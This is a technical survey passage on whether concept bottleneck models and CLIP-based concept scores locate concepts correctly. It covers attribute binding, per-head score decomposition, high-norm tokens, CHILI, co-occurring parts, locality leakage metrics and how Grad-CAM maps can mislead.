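When an image has several colours and several objects, a model also has to work out which colour belongs to which object, a task called attribute binding. A photo of a bird with black wings and a white belly shows both the colour black and a belly, so a model with poor binding can give "black belly" a high score. That score would be wrong, and it would also be a localisation failure because the black comes from the wings.

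Koishigarina and colleagues tested binding on computer-generated scenes with two objects. For each scene, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle", and one with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

They then checked whether the information was missing from CLIP's image vectors by training linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict an object's attribute (the colour of the cube, for example) from the image vector alone. The probes were right at least 95% of the time on all three datasets, even for combinations of object and attribute that weren't in the training data. Probes on the text vectors did even better. As the number of objects in the scene increased, the image probes' accuracy fell gradually from about 90% to 60%, still far above chance.

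So the image vector does contain the right bindings, at least in simple scenes, but comparing it with the text vector doesn't recover them. Koishigarina and colleagues found a partial remedy in multiplying the text vector by a learned matrix *A* before the comparison:

⟨ f_image(x), A · f_text(t) ⟩

Here f_image(x) is the image vector, f_text(t) is the text vector, and the brackets stand for the inner product. Training *A* with correct and swapped captions, while leaving CLIP unchanged, raised accuracy on new scenes from 50–58% to 94–97%. On a benchmark of real photographs with swapped captions, accuracy rose less, from 62% to 74%.

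This matters for label-free CBMs because they have no human concept labels. With those labels, someone could train a concept layer as a linear probe on CLIP's image vectors, and it could learn to separate a black belly from black wings. A model that relies on the CLIP score has to compare the image vector with the text vector for "black belly" instead, which is the step that fails.

Poor concept scores can still be good enough to identify the class. Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, trained a linear classifier to predict bird species from the concept scores of CLIP and similar models. They then gave it the true concept labels in place of the scores, which should work well if the scores mean what their names suggest. The scores were useful for recognising species, but the classifier's weights did not closely match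 the attributes that define each species. In the paper's hypothetical example, red-winged blackbirds usually appear in front of green foliage, so the classifier gives "green" a positive weight for that species.

### Splitting the score by layer, head and patch

We can split a CLIP score into a sum of contributions to find out where it comes from. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) derives this decomposition for CLIP models with a vision transformer as the image encoder.

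A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, whose final value becomes the image vector. The tokens then pass through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately.

Each block adds its output to the existing tokens. The final class token is therefore its starting value plus everything the blocks added to it:

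M(I) = P·z⁰ + Σ_l P·Att_l + Σ_l P·MLP_l

M(I) is the image vector, z⁰ is the starting value of the class token, and Att_l and MLP_l are what the two blocks of layer *l* add to it. The matrix *P* converts the result into the space that images and texts share.

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted sum over all the tokens, so we can split its output further. The contribution of token *i* through head *h* of layer *l* is

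c(i,l,h) = P · a(i,l,h) · W(l,h) · z(i,l−1)

where z(i,l−1) is the token as it enters the layer, W(l,h) is a matrix belonging to the head, and a(i,l,h) is the attention weight, which sets how much the class token takes from token *i*. Taking the inner product of every term with the text vector *t* splits the score in the same way:

S(I,t) = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i ⟨ c(i,l,h), t ⟩ + ε

The remainder ε contains the starting value and the MLP blocks. The real network also normalises its vectors, but for a given image this only rescales and shifts them, so Gandelsman and colleagues can fold the normalisation into the terms.

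The MLP blocks contribute little directly. Replacing the direct contributions of all of them with their averages over many images lowered ImageNet accuracy by only one to three points. Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers.

The table shows invented contributions to the score for "black beak" in a simplified case with two heads and three patches.

| Patch | Head A | Head B | Total |
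|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Wing | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |

The right column is a saliency map for the concept. Here only 2.6 of the 6.6 points (39%) come from the beak. The bottom row shows how much each head adds to the score. Most of the score comes from head B, which responds weakly to the beak.

Gandelsman and colleagues found text descriptions that match what each attention head in CLIP adds to the image vector. Some heads specialise in colours, shapes or numbers of objects. Others respond to places, with descriptions such as "urban subway station" and "cozy home interior".

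The heads for places affect how well CLIP separates waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto other backgrounds. Replacing these heads' contributions with averages raised one CLIP model's accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, from 48% to 73%. Doing the same to ten random heads raised it to 58% at best. With a larger model, replacing the place heads' contributions raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 43%. This is direct evidence that scenery affects CLIP scores, although the test used whole birds and not parts.

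*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* applies a similar split to CLIP models with a convolutional image encoder. These models have far fewer attention heads than concepts to represent, so each head represents several concepts and is harder to interpret.

The split covers only direct effects. By the time a token reaches the last layers, earlier attention blocks have mixed in information from other patches, so the token at the beak may carry information about the wings or the sky. A saliency map made this way shows where the information was in the network's last layers, which can differ from where it was in the photograph.

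### Patches that store information about the whole image

This mixing is extreme in some tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes tokens with unusually long vectors, or high norms, in large vision transformers. They tend to appear in patches with little content, such as a uniform background. There is no fixed cutoff for "unusually long", and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the longest 2% of each model's tokens.

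A classifier trained to recognise images from a single token did much better with a high-norm token than with an ordinary one. But the high-norm tokens had lost information about their own patches. The paper's explanation is that large networks learn which patches are redundant and use those patches' tokens to store information about the whole image.

The heatmap for a concept such as "black beak" can have a bright spot over an empty patch of sky. The sky may have no influence on the score. The token at that position may encode that the photograph shows a crow, which CLIP associates with the words "black beak".

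The paper fixes this by adding extra tokens, called registers, where the network can store this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons and adds the registers to an existing model without retraining it. This removes much of the noise from the maps.

A cleaner map doesn't necessarily mean that the score depends on the right region. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that the class token may then take its information from the registers instead of the patches. If so, much of the score could come from a token that has no location in the image.

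### CHILI: giving less weight to heads that look elsewhere

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the split to build CHILI (Concept Hallucination Inhibition via Localized Interpretability), a method for correcting CLIP scores. It is meant to separate the part of the score that comes from the concept from the part that comes from its context.

The method starts with a separate saliency map for each head. To remove the spikes from high-norm tokens, it applies a median filter of size 3, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood. This removes isolated spikes because the values around them are low, but it would also remove a real response to a small part, such as a beak that fills only one patch.

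Next, the method measures how well each head's map matches the true location of concepts. This requires masks, which mark the pixels that belong to a concept. For each training image, the researchers pick a random concept that is present and take its mask. They mark every patch where the head's filtered map is above its own average, and compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the marked patches and the mask divided by the area covered by either. The weight of a head is then the average over these images of

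1 − exp(−α · IoU)

where α is a constant that controls how quickly the weight rises with the overlap. Multiplying each head's filtered map by its weight and adding everything up gives the object part of the score. The rest of the filtered maps forms the context part.

In the example with two heads, suppose α is 2 and the IoU is always 0.5 for head A and 0.1 for head B. The weights are then 0.63 and 0.18. If we skip the median filter, the object part of the score is 0.63 · 2.6 + 0.18 · 4.0 = 2.36. The beak supplies 1.37 of this, or 58%, up from the original 39%. The other 42% still comes from the wing and the sky, because CHILI reduces the weight of whole heads and doesn't remove any patches. A highly weighted head's contributions from outside the concept region therefore stay in the score. Each head also has the same weight for every concept.

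To test the correction, the researchers reused the photographs of the same class with and without the part. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random photograph with the part scores higher than a random one without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Score | MonumAI | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Spikes removed by the median filter | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.487 |
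| Locate-then-correct | 0.555 | 0.566 | 0.532 |
| CHILI, object part | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |

CHILI improved the AUC on all three datasets, but the results are still close to chance. On the bird dataset, it ranks a photograph with the part above one without it about 53% of the time. Locate-then-correct, an earlier method that also looks for the heads responsible for the errors, performs almost the same.

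Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude from the second row that the high-norm tokens contain information that isn't tied to a location and is prone to hallucination. This may be true, but the row is weak evidence for it, because the full score is no better than chance on ImageNet and the birds, so an uninformative score would match it too.

The maps also improved a little. For parts of objects in ImageNet, the share of pixels that the map classified correctly rose from 70.9% to 71.8%, and the average IoU with the true masks rose from 46.2% to 47.7%. The gains were larger for whole objects, where the average IoU rose from 57.1% to 60.2%. Some improvement was expected because CHILI's weights were tuned using masks, while the original maps were made without them.

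CBMs built on the object part of the score were almost as accurate as those built on the full score. Accuracy fell from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet, and from 65.05% to 64.90% on the bird images. The researchers take the small loss on the bird images as a sign that the model relied mostly on the birds and not on the context. But the corrected scores still barely indicated whether a part was visible. It seems at least as likely that accuracy held up because the scores still carried information about the species, which is enough for the final layer to classify the bird.

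CHILI's biggest practical drawback is that it needs masks. It doesn't retrain CLIP, but a person or another model has to mark where the concepts are, and most people use a label-free CBM because they have no such annotations. The bird experiments again used Grounding DINO's boxes instead of human labels.

### Whether newer encoders do better

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models of the same general design are better at many tasks. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (Miranda, Salaberria et al., 2026) compares CLIP with two of them, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, on attribute binding.

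Each test item had two computer-generated images and two captions that used the same words but swapped an attribute, as in "a red sphere and a blue cylinder" and "a blue sphere and a red cylinder". A model passed only if it matched each image to the right caption and each caption to the right image. This requires the two correct pairs to have the two highest of the four similarities, which would happen 17% of the time if the order were random.

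| Encoder | Whole image and whole caption | Best crop for each phrase |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4% | 24.9% |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5% | 44.7% |
| Perception Encoder, large version | 3.8% | 52.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.5% | 47.6% |
| SigLIP 2, large version | 4.8% | 56.4% |

With the usual comparison of one image vector and one text vector, the newer encoders did slightly better than CLIP, but all stayed well below 17%. A result this low is possible because the similarities are not random. For instance, if one image has higher similarities with both captions, the model fails because it matches one caption to the wrong image. Larger models didn't do much better, and the large Perception Encoder did worse than the small one.

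The right column shows the results when Miranda and colleagues changed the comparison but kept the same encoders. They cut each image into many crops and each caption into phrases such as "red sphere". For each phrase, they took the highest similarity to any crop, then averaged these similarities, including one for the full caption. Pass rates for colours were between 76% and 97%, but those for sizes and quantities stayed between 2% and 20%, which is about what guessing would give or worse.

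Miranda and colleagues, like Koishigarina and colleagues, conclude that the encoders contain more information about binding than the usual score reflects, but the two groups disagree about how easy it is to extract. Koishigarina and colleagues only had to apply a matrix to the text vector. Miranda and colleagues found that even a small transformer didn't help when it worked only with the vectors for the whole image and caption, and that gains from retraining the encoders often disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of images. The matrix did best on scenes like those it was trained on, which may explain much of the difference.

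For a label-free CBM, switching to a newer encoder of this kind probably won't solve the problem as long as the score comes from one vector per image. Scoring crops looks more promising, and the highest-scoring crop also gives a location. But the objects in this test were separate shapes, and both were always present. A crop around a crow's beak also shows much of its head, so "black beak" could still score high because the crop looks like a crow. If the beak is out of view, the method still returns the highest-scoring of many crops, and that score may be fairly high by chance.

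*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) takes a similar approach with an older CLIP model. It removes the step that pools the image into one vector, which leaves a 14 by 14 grid of patches, and compares each patch with a list of attributes. When the list describes a hippopotamus or a Nile crocodile without naming it, the heat maps highlight the right animal. But each heat map averages over the whole list, so it doesn't show whether any single attribute matches the right part of the animal.

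## Why the concept layer can learn the wrong region even from correct targets

Even if the targets correctly record which photographs show a black beak, a concept layer trained on them could learn to compute its "black beak" score from the wings. The targets don't include the beak's location, and if black beaks and black wings always occur together in the training set, the wings predict the target as well as the beak does.

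### One score from many locations

In the usual design, the concept layer receives only the average of the feature map's *N* cells. If z_i is the list of features in cell *i*, the score for a concept with weights *w* and a constant *b* is

s = w · ( (1/N) Σ_i z_i ) + b = (1/N) Σ_i (w · z_i) + b

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order doesn't matter. The score is therefore the mean of the cells' individual contributions, w · z_i, plus the constant.

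For example, a 2 by 2 grid might have the beak in the top left cell and a wing in the bottom right cell, with *b* equal to 0. If only the beak contributes, the four contributions might be (6, 0, 0, 0), which gives a score of 6/4 = 1.5. Contributions of (0, 0, 0, 6), from the wing alone, give the same score. The training loss compares the score with the target, so it is the same in both cases.

The corrections during training don't depend on location either. If *L* is the loss, its gradient with respect to the features in cell *i* is

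∂L/∂z_i = (1/N) · (∂L/∂s) · w

The right side doesn't depend on *i*, so the beak's cell and the wing's cell receive the same correction. In the Label-free CBM, these corrections don't reach the backbone, because training changes only the concept layer.

A network that uses averaging can still use the right region. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, trained a network with average pooling on class labels alone, then used each cell's contribution to find the objects. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the resulting heat map as the sum of the feature maps before averaging, each multiplied by its weight for the class. With five predictions per image, Zhou and colleagues' network failed to locate the object in 37.1% of images, compared with 34.2% for a network trained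 with full supervision.

So a network can learn where objects are without location labels. But while the pixels that best predict "crow" are usually on the crow, those that best predict "black beak" may be on another part of the bird.

### Parts that occur together

The table shows a simplified training set of four photographs, followed by two new photographs. One neuron uses only the colour of the beak, and the other uses only the colour of the wings.

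| Photograph | Black beak | Black wings | Target for "black beak" | Neuron using the beak | Neuron using the wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raven (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Great egret (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cattle egret (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trumpeter swan (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Male blackbird (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

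Both neurons match every training target, so both have zero training loss. Any mixture of the two fits equally well, such as a weight of 0.3 on the beak and 0.7 on the wings. The neurons differ only on the swan and the blackbird, so a test set with the same four species would not show the difference.

Average pooling can even favour the wings, because they are bigger. Suppose the beak fills one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and the wings fill ten. After averaging, the beak's feature is 1/49 and the wings' feature is 10/49. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so if both weights start at zero, the wings' weight grows ten times as fast. Each part's contribution to the concept score is its weight times its feature, so the wings contribute 100 times as much as the beak. Real features don't match parts this neatly, but the calculation suggests why small parts could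 be especially hard for the concept layer to learn.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) used computer-generated scenes to test the effect of co-occurrence between concepts. Each scene contained two to four objects, and the concepts were six shapes. In some training sets, two of the shapes always appeared together or not at all. These two shapes were not linked in the test scenes.

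When the linked shapes were a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1%. It had apparently learned what a torus looks like and used that to predict both concepts. With a sphere and a cylinder, accuracy was about 71% for both.

In scenes with a torus and an icosphere, accuracy on the icosphere started to fall only when the correlation between the two shapes reached about 0.9. With less training data, it started to fall at lower correlations. A small share of counterexamples can therefore be enough to separate two concepts if the training set is large enough to include a useful number of them.

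Heidemann and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a CBM trained on the bird dataset CUB. When they removed the bill from a photograph, the model still predicted three concepts about the bill with high confidence. When they removed the whole head, it still predicted two of the three. This was only one example, but the test set showed a similar pattern. For pairs of strongly correlated concepts, the model was less accurate on photographs that had only one of the two.

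### Bird models trained on human labels

CBMs trained on human concept labels let us study the concept predictor without the errors in CLIP's scores. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues drew saliency maps for such models on CUB in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They mainly used Integrated Gradients, which adds up a score's gradients as a blank or noisy image gradually turns into the photograph.

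Margeloiu and colleagues tried three saliency methods. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg color", none of the methods highlighted the leg. The models had predicted the concepts correctly on these photographs, which came from the training set. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a handful of maps, and they caution that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs.

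One possible cause is joint training, which lets the class loss shape the concept scores. To test this, Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee X-ray models with a single concept each. The typical error in the grade was 0.44 to 0.50 with joint training, but 0.59 to 0.80 for a model given the concept's true value, so the jointly trained score must have carried extra information about the grade. This is called leakage. Training the two parts of the model independently removed the advantage. But on the birds, the independently trained model's maps also missed the concept regions, so leakage from joint training can't fully explain why the maps miss them.

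Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The relevance generally spread over the whole bird, often with a strong response at the eyes, and different concepts with similar scores tended to have similar relevance maps. Although the model got 96.85% of the concept labels right, the most relevant pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the annotated centre of the part, in images 299 pixels wide.

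Their backbone, VGG-16, normally passes its whole grid to the final layers instead of averaging it into one list, so average pooling can't be the only cause.

The labels are another likely cause. All photographs of a species share the same concept labels, so any feature that identifies the species is enough to predict every label. Furby and colleagues point out that male and female mallards share one set of labels despite looking different.

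When a crow's wings are out of view, the model can match the label "black wings" only by using the wrong region. The bird experiments therefore mix the effect of labels that disagree with the photograph with the effect of parts that occur together.

### Replacing the average

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) suspected that average pooling lets the concept layer learn the wrong region, because it mixes features from different regions before the model predicts any concept. In one of their examples, a standard CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the image.

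To compare models, they defined a concept trustworthiness score. For each concept and photograph, they find the peak of the saliency map and draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it. The model passes if the box contains the annotated part:

S = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x in I_c} 1[ r_true(x) ⊆ r_c(x) ]

Here *C* is the number of concepts, I_c is the set of photographs that have concept *c*, r_true is the true region and r_c is the box. The bracket is 1 if the box contains the true region and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues first crop the photographs to the bird, so that all birds are about the same size.

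They then replaced the average with prototypes, which are lists of features that the model learns during training. The model compares each prototype with every cell of the grid and keeps only its highest similarity. A linear layer turns these similarities into concept scores. The table gives the trustworthiness score in percent, with species accuracy in brackets, for three of the eight backbones they tested.

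| Backbone | Standard CBM | Prototypes | Prototypes with three added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.6 (77.2) | 44.6 (77.2) | 62.8 (78.6) |
| ResNet-34 | 21.1 (79.1) | 43.2 (80.3) | 70.5 (81.1) |
| Swin-S, a transformer | 11.7 (81.5) | 30.2 (83.5) | 42.4 (83.7) |

Across all eight backbones, the standard CBM scored between 11.7 and 26.2. At the usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, the box covers about 16% of the image, so the lowest scores are no better than we would expect from a randomly placed box.

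The prototypes roughly doubled the score, but this isn't a fair test of average pooling because the maps were made differently for the two kinds of model. For the standard CBMs, Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. For their own model, they averaged the maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for the concept. Some of the improvement may come from this better way of making the map.

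Taking the maximum doesn't determine the location either. On the 2 by 2 grid, (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6) both have a maximum of 6. But a response spread over the bird now scores lower than a concentrated one with the same mean. The contributions (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) have the same mean as (6, 0, 0, 0), but their maximum is only 1.5. A prototype is therefore more likely to represent one part of the bird, though that part may still be the wrong one.

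A cell in a deep network's last grid also doesn't necessarily describe the pixels at the same position in the image, so a heat map can highlight the beak when the information came from elsewhere. Two of the added losses deal with this problem. One makes the similarities between cells in the last grid match those in an earlier grid, which is closer to the pixels. The other flips or rotates the image and requires the grid to change in the same way.

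The third loss addresses concepts that occur together. It pulls the centres of the maps for "black beak" and "long beak" towards each other and pushes both away from the centre for "black wings". On ResNet-34 it raised the trustworthiness score from 52.4 to 64.1, more than either of the other two losses. It needs no annotated locations, but someone has to specify which concepts belong to the same part.

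Huang and colleagues also tested their model without saliency maps, by blacking out the part that each concept describes. This lowered concept accuracy more in the model with the three losses than in the one with prototypes alone, although the two were about equally accurate on intact photographs. The added losses therefore made the concept scores depend more on the right parts.

### Changing the pixels outside the region

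Raman and colleagues test more directly whether a concept score depends on pixels outside its concept region. They define three metrics and average each over images. In the formulas below, g_j(x) is the score for concept *j* on image *x*, between 0 and 1, and *k* is the number of concepts.

Locality leakage is the largest change in the score that anyone could cause by altering only pixels outside the region:

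(1/k) Σ_j max | g_j(x′) − g_j(x) |, over all x′ identical to x inside the region of concept j

Despite its name, this measure differs from leakage of class information. A value of 1 means that changing the image outside the region can switch the concept prediction from a completely confident "absent" to a completely confident "present", or the reverse.

Locality intervention replaces the image with another one from the dataset that has the same label for the concept:

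(1/k) Σ_j max | g_j(x′) − g_j(x) |, over all x′ in the dataset with the same label for concept j

This avoids unnatural images. But the beak may also look different in the other photograph, so a change in the score isn't necessarily caused by something outside the region.

Locality masking covers one part of the image and has two versions. With M(x, j) for the image with the region of concept *j* covered, and S_j for the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with it, they are

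relevant: (1/k) Σ_j | g_j(M(x, j)) − g_j(x) |

irrelevant: (1/k) Σ_j (1/|S_j|) Σ_{m in S_j} | g_j(M(x, m)) − g_j(x) |

A model that uses the right regions should have a high relevant value and an irrelevant value near zero.

For a controlled test, Raman and colleagues generated images with one, two, four or eight objects, each a square or a triangle. The concepts were the shapes at each location. The shapes were independent of one another, so using the wrong object could not improve a model's concept predictions.

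All the convolutional networks trained on these images predicted the concepts perfectly, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every one and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Depth seemed to affect leakage more than the number of parameters or the size of the image area a unit can respond to did. Stopping training early or penalising large weights reduced leakage substantially only when it also lowered accuracy. With training on adversarial examples, leakage was still between 0.6 and 0.9.

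These numbers describe only the worst change that a search algorithm could find. Masking gives a different result. The table shows the average change in a concept score for the standard seven-layer CBM on the synthetic images, CUB, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons.

| Dataset | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
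|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |

The synthetic-shapes model had a locality leakage of 1.000, but covering an unrelated object changed its scores by only 0.052, so in ordinary use it mostly relied on the right object. On the bird images, covering the relevant part changed the score barely more than covering an unrelated one.

The bird result doesn't depend on the colour of the mask, since filling it with the average colour instead of black gave a similar pattern. For concepts about the tail, larger masks also barely changed the confident predictions. The researchers suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from the rest of the body, perhaps because some tails in the dataset are out of view.

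### Predicting one concept from the others

Raman and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why correlated concepts allow accurate predictions from the wrong evidence. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, such as "black beak". It has *s* clues of the form "if the wings are black, the beak is black". Each clue is right at least 1 − α of the time when it applies, and each applies to at least a share β of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

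α + (1 − β)^s

The proof constructs this predictor, which checks the clues in order, follows the first one that applies, and guesses "absent" if none does. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound on its error is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, so the predictor would be right at least 92% of the time without using any pixels from the beak.

The proof multiplies the probabilities as if the clues applied independently, which is rarely true of the parts of a bird. If the ten clues are ten parts that are always black together, at least one clue applies to 30% of the images, not 97%. The formula also shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. It mainly illustrates how little the beak itself may matter to concept accuracy.

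Raman and colleagues recommend caution in interpreting concept scores. They also recommend large datasets with many combinations of concepts, smaller models, and models that represent each concept with more than one number.

The advice on datasets has the best support. When the training set contained half of the available concept combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on the synthetic images with eight objects and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But leaving out combinations also left out training images, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

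The evidence for smaller models is weaker because it comes from locality leakage in convolutional networks. In fully connected networks, greater depth didn't consistently increase leakage. The evidence for richer concept representations is also mixed. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept as a vector, lowered locality leakage on the synthetic images from 1.000 to 0.724, but covering an unrelated object changed their scores by 0.355, compared with 0.052 for the standard CBM.

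### When the training data lead to the right region

The clearest evidence that the data matter comes from a dataset of playing-card images. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) generated images of three playing cards on random backgrounds. The concepts were the cards, and the class was the kind of poker hand. Every label was correct, and every card with a positive label was visible.

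They made three versions with 10,000 images each. The first used random cards from the full deck. The second balanced the kinds of hand, which made some cards appear together more often. The third used only 11 cards, with one fixed set of three cards for each of the six kinds of hand. In this version, the two and the four of hearts always appeared together.

With the first two versions, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. An ordinary network trained without concept labels had 30% to 40%, close to the third expected by chance. With the fixed hands, most concepts had only a low share of their positive relevance on the correct card, although the models predicted at least 99.98% of the concept labels correctly on average.

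In the version with fixed hands, the exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades. Each appeared in two different hands, and the model used the right card for both. The five of clubs also had a high share, but only because the model used that card for other concepts too. So a model can learn to use the right card even from labels that apply to a whole class, if that card appears alongside sufficiently different cards.

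The versions used the same network and number of images, and none had wrong labels. This is fairly convincing evidence that co-occurrence alone can cause localisation failures. Cards are an easy case, though, because each is a separate object whose appearance hardly varies.

Furby and colleagues then used CheXpert, a set of about 224,000 chest X-rays, with 13 observations such as fractures and fluid around the lungs as concepts. They compared models trained on the original labels, which differ from image to image, with models trained on subsets in which every image of a given class had the same concepts. With the original labels, the maps for different concepts were distinct and often overlapped the areas radiologists had outlined, but the models trained on the subsets produced nearly the same map for every concept.

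The improvement was limited. Even for the best concept, an average of just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the radiologists' outlines. For some concepts, such as "lung opacity", the fixed combinations gave a higher share, perhaps because the model used the lungs for everything. The original labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports and contained errors. The subsets, at 636 to 44,974 images, were also much smaller than the full dataset, which may explain some of the difference.

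### Which errors better labels could remove

Labelling each photograph separately, and marking a concept as present only when it is visible, would remove the errors that come from labelling whole species. A model would no longer be trained to predict "black wings" for a crow whose wings are hidden. Those photographs would instead become counterexamples, because a model that predicts the concept from the crow's head would get them wrong.

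Label-free CBMs need this correction too, because CLIP's scores for parts vary mostly with the kind of bird and so resemble species-level labels. The detector labels in VLG-CBM also depend partly on the species.

More accurate labels don't help if the photographs contain no counterexamples. Every label in the table of crows and egrets is correct, but the training set lacks a swan or a blackbird. When a few counterexamples exist, training can give them more weight. Heidemann and colleagues tried this with a separate model for each concept and report promising first results. However, some combinations of concepts are rare in nature. A blue forehead and a blue crown are among the most strongly correlated concepts in CUB, and photographs of birds with only one of them may be hard to find. Editing images could supply the missing combinations.

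Better labels also can't supply features that the backbone doesn't have. If a fixed backbone responds to black plumage the same way wherever it occurs, no choice of weights in the concept layer can separate a black belly from black wings after averaging. And when both the beak and the wings fit all the labels, the loss is the same for (6, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6), however carefully people made the labels. Ruling out the wrong one requires information about location or a constraint on which cells may contribute to the score.

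## How the place of a concept is measured, and what each measure misses

A score of 1.5 for "black beak" looks the same whether it came from the beak or the wings. To find out which, researchers can make a saliency map and compare it with the position of the beak, or they can change some pixels and see how the score changes. Jeon and colleagues did both for label-free CBMs.

Their map test has four steps, each of which affects the result. They choose a concept that the photograph shows, then make a Grad-CAM map of its score from the last convolutional block of the backbone. They keep the area where the map reaches at least half its highest value. Then they compare this area with a point or box that people have drawn on the photograph.

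### Choosing the concepts

Jeon and colleagues started from the concepts that contributed most to a prediction, usually the top ten, and asked GPT-4o which of them appeared in the photograph. They told it to accept partial matches and to answer yes when unsure. This made the answers less random, but it probably also led GPT-4o to accept some concepts that the photographs don't show.

This procedure tests each model on its own list of concepts. The test is easier for a model that relies mostly on wings and bellies than for one that relies on beaks and eyes, because large parts are easier to hit. The procedure also leaves out concepts that GPT-4o judged absent, since they have no correct location. The map test therefore doesn't count it as an error when a model scores "long tail" highly in an image where the tail is out of view.

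The researchers annotated 300 images per dataset, or 100 for a set of skin disease photographs. Except on the skin images, they marked only the part named in the concept, so "striped blue wing" and "solid yellow wing" have the same correct location. A score that responds to any wing, whatever its colour, would therefore count as correctly located.

As a check, they repeated the test on the whole bird dataset, using its human concept labels instead of GPT-4o. The ranking of the three models they compared didn't change, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain it.

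### What Grad-CAM computes

Let A^k_ij be the *k*-th number (or channel) in cell (*i*, *j*) of the feature map, let *N* be the number of cells, and let *s* be the concept score. Selvaraju and colleagues first compute one weight per channel by averaging the gradient over all cells:

α_k = (1/N) Σ_ij ∂s/∂A^k_ij

They then add up the weighted channels in each cell and set negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU:

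L_ij = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij )

The ReLU keeps only the evidence in favour of the score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted areas beyond the right object.

The usual label-free CBM has average pooling and a linear concept layer, so each channel's gradient is the same in every cell. The Grad-CAM map, before the ReLU, therefore shows each cell's exact share of the concept score.

The ReLU sets negative shares to zero, so a score can depend heavily on the wrong region without the map showing it. Suppose the cells of a 2 by 2 grid have shares of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and −0.75, which add up to a score of 1. The map shows 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If the last cell lies on the wing, the wing lowers the "black beak" score by 0.75, but the map leaves it blank. Dividing by the highest value also hides the size of the score, so a weak response and a strong one can produce identical maps.

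Jeon and colleagues' model has an advantage on this test because one of its training losses moves the Grad-CAM map, before the ReLU, closer to a target map. Its overlap scores therefore partly measure what the training optimised, so tests that change the pixels are more informative for this model.

### When the map highlights what the network cannot use

Many networks don't average the grid, and in those networks Grad-CAM can give even the cells wrong values. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to the averaged gradient. Suppose one channel has the value 4 in both the beak's cell and the wing's cell, and the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0, so the whole score of 8 comes from the beak. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, 2 and 0, to 1 and gives both cells a value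 of 4. HiResCAM, their alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient and gives 8 for the beak and 0 for the wing.

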